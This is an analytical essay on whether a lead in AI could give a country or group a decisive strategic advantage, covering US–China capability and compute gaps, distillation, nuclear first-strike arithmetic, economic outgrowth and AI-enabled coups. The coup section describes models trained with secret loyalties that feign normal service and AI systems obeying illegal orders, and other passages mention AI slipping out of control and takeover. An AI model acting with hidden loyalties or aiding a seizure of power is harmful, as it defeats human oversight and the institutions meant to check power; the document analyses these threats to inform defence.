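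By October, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places six to seven months behind on hacking. The gap may have widened since. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months, but did not explain how this figure was calculated. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, with 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so the new tests may account for part of the apparent widening.

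The best-supported estimate is that the two countries are seven or eight months apart in general ability. Lower estimates come mostly from public benchmarks or generous definitions of catching up, and nobody has yet published a measurement that supports the nine-month figure.

### Computing power

The gap in computing power, or *compute*, is larger and easier to see. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. The ratio between the United States and China as a whole could be quite different, since China also has much bigger technology firms, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

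Ho had too little data on total budgets to measure how the overall gap had changed. He guessed, with little confidence, that it had stayed about the same, which would explain why Chinese models had not fallen much further behind. He doubted that it would narrow much within two or three years, because American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and China cannot quickly make enough of its own. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion. China would therefore need about 25 Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip, ignoring differences in memory and networking.

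Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers often mistake resources like electricity for an AI lead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it.

More compute does not always produce a better model. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and came within 2 points of it five months later. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, for which the company xAI may have used more than 80 times as much. (The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.)

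A developer with less compute can save compute on the final training run by copying methods that others have already tested. It saves less on research, because it still has to find out which methods work on its own models. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

### How advances spread

Followers learn a lot from the leader's published work, and sometimes just from knowing that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

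Imitation still takes time. Ho notes that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those who publish their methods and release their models openly.

Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs. This probably spreads ideas faster among American companies, which often hire from one another, than from the United States to China. Prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to figures Qian cites. She adds that Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and that their shortage of compute leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

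A trailing developer can learn from a rival's finished model without knowing how the rival built it. In *distillation*, the developer trains its own model on large numbers of the rival model's answers. Fast Company Middle East reported that Google complained that someone had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

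Ho roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, but not tenfold. It requires a modest amount of text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. But a much smaller model cannot learn everything the original can do. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a distilled model of nearly the same size solved 72.6% and one about 25 times smaller solved 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. A model typically needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and that training takes more compute.

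The leader can make distillation harder by hiding its models' reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or refusing to sell its best models. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Around the same time, the US government tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the loss of this rented capacity had delayed Zhipu AI's releases.

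Theft could close a gap faster than any legal route. DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft after the launch of Kimi K3. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model without training it. But the thief would still need a lot of chips to run many copies, and could not learn from the weights alone how to build the next model.

### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

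In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

That same month, Anthropic said in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This finding is also self-reported, but the two are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require cutting the time in half, and the people who supervise Claude also need time to check its work.

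Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Epoch's index fits that judgement, because its top score has followed a roughly straight line since September 2024, and a strong feedback loop should eventually bend that line upwards. But the index covers few unreleased models, so an acceleration inside a company might not appear until months after it began.

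### Does a close race rule out a winner?

The economist Brad DeLong writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over the rest has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" business, which is a common conclusion to draw from narrow gaps. He is writing about profits, where small differences in quality may matter little, but the same reasoning could suggest that nobody will gain a decisive advantage.

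Percentage differences between scores on Epoch's index are misleading because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by giving one older model 130 points and GPT-5 150. A model with 159 points scores 6% higher than one with 150, but if Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the same nine-point gap would be 18%.

The published record also leaves out some of the strongest systems. Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos 5, which it said had the strongest hacking abilities of any model in the world. Epoch lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research as unreleased and gives it no score. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate may understate the true gap because leading companies hold back models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

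Withholding a model can lengthen a lead without any improvement in the leader's research. If a follower needs four months after each release to match the new model, and the leader starts using its models privately for six months before releasing them, the follower will be ten months behind instead of four. But a competitor may also have an equally good unreleased model, so withheld models make the gaps less certain and could hide either a long lead or a close race.

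Compute would matter more if AI systems did most of the research. Today, a company with ten times as many chips cannot hire ten times as many excellent researchers. If its researchers were AI systems, it could run ten times as many copies as a competitor with an equally good model and still give each copy as much compute for experiments as the competitor does. Ho expects this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

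The lead changed 17 times while people still led most AI research and companies sold most of their best models to the public within months. This is good evidence that no company can stay in first place for long under those conditions, but weaker evidence about a race in which AI systems do the research and companies keep the results to themselves. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time from four months to two weeks, a seven-week lead would mean a ratio of about 11 instead of 1.3, and whichever company happened to be ahead that month would have the advantage.

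## Could a lead in AI defeat armed rivals?

A company or state that pulled far ahead in AI would still face armed rivals, some with nuclear weapons. It would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could use its AI to defeat them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists gaining the power to defeat rivals from an AI lead as a separate challenge from keeping the lead.

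### The case that a short lead would be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a lead in AI could quickly become a military lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to superintelligence, he predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army could have gone from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He concludes that a lead of one to three years could be decisive.

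Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched defender. But the coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, which he estimates gave it a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

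The example best fits the longer leads in Aschenbrenner's range. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, similar to the coalition's lead. The current American lead over China, probably seven or eight months, would equal only six or seven years. Aschenbrenner thinks months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but for eight months to equal 25 years, military technology would have to advance almost 40 times as fast as usual.

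Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear powers. Better sensors would find their submarines and mobile missiles, tiny drones would sabotage their forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Aschenbrenner repeatedly for the dominance doctrine. The doctrine requires the front-runner to gain a lead that nobody can close, turn its AI into new weapons and defences, and keep that AI under control. If the front-runner loses control, the AI may gain the advantage instead.

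A state could also gain military superiority without gaining full control over its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals in most ways, for example by crippling their infrastructure, but cannot remove their nuclear deterrents. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn the nuclear balance and do what it liked with its rivals. Only the monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, so the argument depends on whether AI can overcome nuclear retaliation.

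### What a first strike would have to overcome

A country has a *second strike* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. This ability can protect a country that is otherwise weak. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion.

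Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival may outbid a much stronger opponent that cares less. If Fearon is right, an AI lead could make a country enormously rich and give it the world's best conventional army without letting it conquer a nuclear power.

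In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how AI might prevent a second strike, or nuclear retaliation. An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, disable the network that commands them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor and coordinate fleets of underwater drones. The defender could respond with jamming and decoys, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon cites a colleague's suggestion that Russia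 could put some submarines in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of any enemy navy.

The United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well during parts of the Cold War, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI may be more useful for finding these, since the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that better intelligence could make preventive strikes feasible with a much lower risk of retaliation. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires AI as good as the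 attacker's.

Missile defence is also difficult. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China take about half an hour to arrive, travel at up to 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys that look like warheads. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of some 300 Iranian missiles in one attack. The same success rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through. Even if a defence became perfect, Fearon expects rivals to find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

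An attacker that could stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons might not have to find or intercept them. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same threat. But the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit.

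Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles if an attack killed the leadership. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that automated systems like this one can discourage a first strike by making retaliation more certain, but opposes leaving nuclear decisions to machines.

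The attacker would have to overcome all these defences within minutes or hours, at the first attempt. It could not rehearse against the real targets, because a test attack on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. It could run simulations, but their accuracy would depend on its knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps must all go right. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to be 100% certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

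### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose a rival has 100 deliverable warheads, and the attacker has the same probability of stopping each one, either before launch or in flight. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping them all is that probability raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number of 100 that get through | Chance of stopping all 100 | Chance of stopping all 1,000 |
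|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

If an attacker has a 95% chance of stopping each of a rival's 100 warheads, independently of the others, five get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is only 0.6%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the attacker has about a one in ten chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

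An AI leader might come close to stopping all of a rival's warheads by improving several systems at once, even if no single system could do so alone. For example, if a first strike destroys 95% of the warheads and missile defence stops 98% of the rest, the two together stop 99.9%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. Leaving out the cost of mounting the attack, the prize must be worth at least

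*D*(1 − π)/π

where π is the chance of disarming the rival and *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. With a 0.6% chance of success, the prize must be worth almost 170 times the damage. With a 90% chance, it need only be worth about a tenth of the damage. The paper itself doesn't think this formula protects anyone in an AI race, because it assumes that whoever builds human-level AI first will dominate everyone else completely. But that is the very point in dispute.

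The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. Many academics think this is roughly right, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says their view is that a 95% effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged.

American policy has long followed a different approach, called *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as much better than losing 20. At the 95% success rate, an attacker willing to accept up to five nuclear explosions would stay within that limit about 62% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an attacker that would accept none. How much damage a government would accept is a political question that better AI cannot settle.

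The assumption of independence is doubtful because many warheads travel together. One submarine can carry as many as 200. If all 100 warheads are on a single submarine, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking it in time, there is a 5% chance that the attacker faces all 100. If the warheads are spread evenly over five submarines, each with the same 95% chance of being sunk, the chance of stopping them all falls to 77%, and any failure leaves at least 20. The average number that get through is five in both cases.

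The attacker's mistakes may also have a common cause, such as a new decoy that fools all of its sensors. Suppose it correctly calculates a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, given the defences it knows about. But there is a one in five chance that the rival has a secret countermeasure, which would cut that figure to 50%. The chance of stopping all 100 warheads then falls from 90% to 72%, and if the countermeasure exists, about 50 get through. Without a rehearsal, the attacker may learn of the countermeasure only when the warheads arrive.

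Disabling the command system would affect the chance of retaliation even more, since it could stop every warhead at once. If an attack on the network has a 90% chance of blocking all launch orders, the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6% to slightly over 90%, even if the attacker can stop only 95% of warheads by other means. But if there is an even chance that the rival's forces will fire without orders, that figure falls to about 45%. Fearon also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Winter-Levy suggests that hacking might be most useful for delaying retaliation while the attacker looks for the remaining weapons.

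### Cheaper weapons and unknown weapons

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a successful first strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a country can defeat its rival's missile defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender could outbuild the attacker instead. Pimpale thinks a country with an AI lead could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. It could then afford huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while a rival with weaker AI would still pay the old prices.

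Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and the remaining 31–51% on production. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70–80%. He argues that much of the price of components covers design and testing. A device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This makes large savings plausible but doesn't show that they would extend to all of production. The defender can also add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors.

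Aschenbrenner has a more general reply to doubts about finding submarines or intercepting missiles. He expects superintelligence to invent completely new kinds of weapons and defences, which an analysis of today's technology would miss. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along, because someone can imagine an AI that gets around any protection a country adopts.

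Fearon prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, for example, or predict an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. Even within these limits, a new kind of sensor might make finding the weapons much easier. Nobody can describe such a sensor now, but that is only weak evidence that none is possible.

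Before its rivals caught up, the leader would still have to build and test whatever its AI invented. Suppose a worldwide system of sensors and interceptors would normally take 15 years to develop and deploy. At ten times the usual speed it would take 18 months, more than twice as long as the current American lead over China. To finish in six months, all the work, including construction, test flights and repairs, would have to go at 30 times the usual speed. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, which could eventually make production very fast. But someone has to build the first robots and factories at a speed closer to today's.

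Armed forces also take time to learn how to use new equipment. Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and bureaucracy to lag behind the technology even if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months. AI could replace some tests with simulations, but the simulations would need accurate data about the rival's decoys and countermeasures, which the rival has a strong incentive to hide or falsify.

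Software is the main exception. If a leader already had the necessary satellite images and intercepted signals, a better method of analysing them could suddenly reveal where many weapons were. This might need little new equipment, and rivals might not notice it, whereas they could see a huge new missile defence being built and respond. Winter-Levy thinks such an advance could create a dangerous period in which a first strike looked possible. If a lead of only a few months were ever enough to disarm a nuclear power, the leader would probably do it with better intelligence, hacking and the weapons it already had.

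### Why better weapons don't always win wars

Even a leader that had solved the nuclear problem might be unable to impose its will. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite having far better technology. In his newspaper column *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, Jagannathan (2026) adds the wars between the United States and Iran and between Russia and Ukraine. Neither war had ended when he wrote, so they show only that superior weapons had not brought a quick victory.

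The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's own example, supports part of this objection. The coalition crushed the Iraqi army, but its aim was to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. So although the war shows how much a technological lead can do against tanks in a desert, it is little evidence of how easily the winner could have governed Iraq.

In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States used only part of its strength and cared less about the outcome than its opponents did. A state or AI system trying to take over the world might commit everything it had. Its task might also be easier, since disabling a rival's armed forces doesn't require the consent of the rival's population. Occupation could become easier too. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with millions of robot police, which would not tire or change sides as human soldiers sometimes do. Human armies' past failures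 to control hostile populations are therefore weaker evidence about what armies of machines could do.

A human government would also have to be willing to attack. It might have to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a prediction it had never been able to test. American leaders held back when they alone had nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted the public would tolerate such an attack. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles with smaller warheads to reduce first-strike deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which could make a future government less reluctant.

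## Could a leader gain control without a war?

Nuclear weapons may protect a country from invasion, but they don't stop a rival from growing far richer, or a small group from seizing the government that controls the weapons. Either could bring someone closer to a decisive strategic advantage without a war between states. Misaligned AI systems might also gain power by working through people and institutions.

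### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a paper by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, describes how a country might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

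In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. AI that could do all mental and physical work might speed this up. A country could spend its income on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more income to spend on more of them. Growth would then be superexponential, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

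Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they don't trade goods or share technology. Under the growth equation in Davidson's paper, by the time the larger bloc reaches 99% of world output, its economy has grown almost 200-fold and the smaller bloc's has tripled. For one country to become this dominant, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson finds it plausible that the number of robots and factories could one day double within weeks.

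Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow the American one. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past that mark on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A quarter cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.)

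No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade cutting every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. But the example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its old size while the rest of the world fell only to a half, the two sides would have equal output.

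The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from selling many of their inventions, even though the sales would make the country richer. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so AI companies would have good reason to use their systems there. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its German owners might keep most of the profit.

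Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Many Americans would object to shutting out friendly democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves, for the sake of dominance. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely make the effort together, by extending their existing controls on AI chips so that they could outgrow authoritarian countries.

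Such an alliance would have a cooperation problem of its own. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to stay out of the first group, because they might be on the losing side of a later split. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

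Even a leader with 90% of world output might lose its position once its technology could improve no further and others caught up. Resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would be far richer than everyone else combined. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of them and be no more dominant than before. But a country with 90% could keep that share after its rivals caught up. Shares would become more unequal only if the first to arrive could shut the others out, and Davidson doesn't try to settle whether they could.

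A single company would have a harder task. It would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. Davidson at first expected that soon after AI reached human level, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with less than $1.7 trillion. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because AI software might improve enormously before the race to build robots began.

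Grace's reading group discussed a billion-dollar project becoming 10,000 times as productive. If that happened and output rose in proportion, the project would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's world economy. A project with a $100 billion budget would need only a 100-fold rise to produce as much.

The participant who objected that a project need only overpower the world's armies also suggested that a project could come to dominate without producing much, by stealing wealth faster than the world created it. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he saw one way for a small project to become dominant suddenly. If the ability to do AI research quickly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%.

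### Can followers copy fast enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how hard it would be to stop technology from spreading. He argued that leaks and spying would hardly speed up during a takeoff, because people would still do the copying. If AI made one country's research 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart its latest product and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete.

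He also expected fewer leaks. Once AI systems did the research, perhaps no human employee would know the important secrets, and a spy could not get hired onto a research team made up of AI systems. The leader could also use its AI to defend its computers against hackers who had weaker AI.

Davidson replied that followers would have AI too. An engineer who copies a product starts with more clues than one who invents it, so if AI makes inventing 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with similar AI, but thought a follower six months behind in an intelligence explosion would have much weaker AI and would copy far more slowly than the leader invented. Davidson agreed that this could leave a country like Germany too slow to keep up.

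They still disagreed about what would happen when the rapid improvement in software ended. Davidson expected followers to get AI about as good as the leader's. If the world then took many years to build robots and factories, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected this building to begin before the software improvement ended, so that the leader would already have most of the world's useful physical capital when its rivals' AI caught up.

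The outcome therefore depends on how quickly physical capital can double. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's useful capital and a six-month lead, and everyone else's capital stays the same. To reach half the total in that time, the leader must triple its capital, so it must double at least every 3.8 months. If doubling takes a year instead, the leader has only about a third of the total after six months.

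Existing companies could also slow the leader down. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chip-making machines, or wait six months and make a deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, hacking it, or paying its suppliers and staff to defect. Some of these methods would be theft or bribery, so a leader in a hurry might not stay within the peaceful norms Davidson had assumed.

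### RAND's leader and follower

In a RAND model of when an economic lead lasts, Sytsma compares a leader and a follower on how capable their AI is, how widely they deploy it, and what infrastructure they have for running it. He calls a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback a *decisive economic advantage*.

The leader can widen its lead through an intelligence explosion, through wider use of AI, or by spending its extra income on chips and data centres. This spending can widen the lead even when hardware is scarce and ideas spread freely.

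When hardware limits both sides and investment responds quickly, the lead grows through this spending if

*bm* > *p*(*h* + *m*)

Here *b* is again how much the technology improves through use, and *p* is the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself (negative if the gap tends to close). *h* is the same rate for the hardware gap, and *m* is how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware.

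In one of Sytsma's examples, *p* and *h* are both −0.2, *b* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.1. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows, and the gap (measured as a logarithm) eventually doubles about every four and a half years. In another example, *p* and *h* are both −0.15, *b* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.05. The left side is then 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the follower catches up, but slowly. If the leader's technology starts out four times as good as the follower's, it will still be about twice as good some 30 years later.

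Because nobody knows the real values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a temporary advantage lasting three, six, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, that means the leader's income grows about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years.

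The follower was on course to catch up in about a fifth of the simulations. In the rest, the lead was growing, but usually slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 46% of simulations, and a 24-month head start did so in 62%. But the share of simulations in which the follower was catching up hardly changed.

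These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose for *p*, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes a lead in technology self-reinforcing. Something like an intelligence explosion was therefore built into about five-eighths of the simulations. The top of the range also depends on guesses, including that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed in software despite copying by others. A narrower range would have produced fewer runaway leads.

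The assumption matters a great deal, because 96% of the 100-fold gaps occurred in simulations with this kind of self-reinforcing progress. Only 82 occurred without it, and all but two of those came from reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some of the gaps with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

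He also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example through controls on chips and other supplies. *Ecosystem containment* limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared within 20 years.

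| Source of the growing lead | Follower's policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Use and reinvestment | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Use and reinvestment | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps caused by an intelligence explosion, roughly twice as many as when the follower waited for a fivefold gap. But a follower can restrict the leader's access to chips only if it has some control over their supply, and at present the United States, which is ahead, restricts China's access.

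Even a 100-fold income gap wouldn't automatically give the leader control. Sytsma's model covers income but leaves out military power and alliances. By Fearon's reasoning about North Korea, a poor country with nuclear weapons might still be safe from invasion.

A very rich leader could nevertheless attempt nuclear defences that no country can afford today. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it is meant to stop. If two rivals spent the same share of their income, one with 100 times the other's income could buy ten interceptors for every missile. It would still need interceptors that worked and a way to deal with submarines and smuggled bombs.

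### Seizing a state from within

A group could take control of a powerful state without first overtaking other countries. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a few people, or even one, might use AI to seize power. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter version of their argument, names heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to try, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies.

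AI could replace people who might refuse to help a leader take control. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and a coup can fail if enough of them disobey. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only the head of state, mass refusal would no longer be possible. A leader who already had authority over the armed forces might not need better AI than anyone else, as long as the systems obeyed illegal orders.

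The systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve them while it appeared to work normally for its users. If the army and government ministries then adopted the model, that person could gain influence over institutions they had no right to command. The danger would be greatest if every ministry used the same model, because one hidden loyalty would then affect all of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI from several independent companies, which would force a plotter to corrupt several models. They also want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties.

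A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Senior staff at a company or in government might use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else could, and gradually gain enough power for a coup. This is the mechanism most sensitive to a lead in AI. A company only two months ahead of its competitors might still have far better AI than the courts, legislators and journalists meant to keep it in check, especially if it had not yet released its best model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several other parties.

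None of these mechanisms requires the plotters to find submarines or shoot down missiles. If they took over a nuclear power, they would acquire its arsenal rather than face it. A coup might still involve violence, but the plotters' main opponents would be their own country's institutions, which have not prepared for an attack by superhuman AI.

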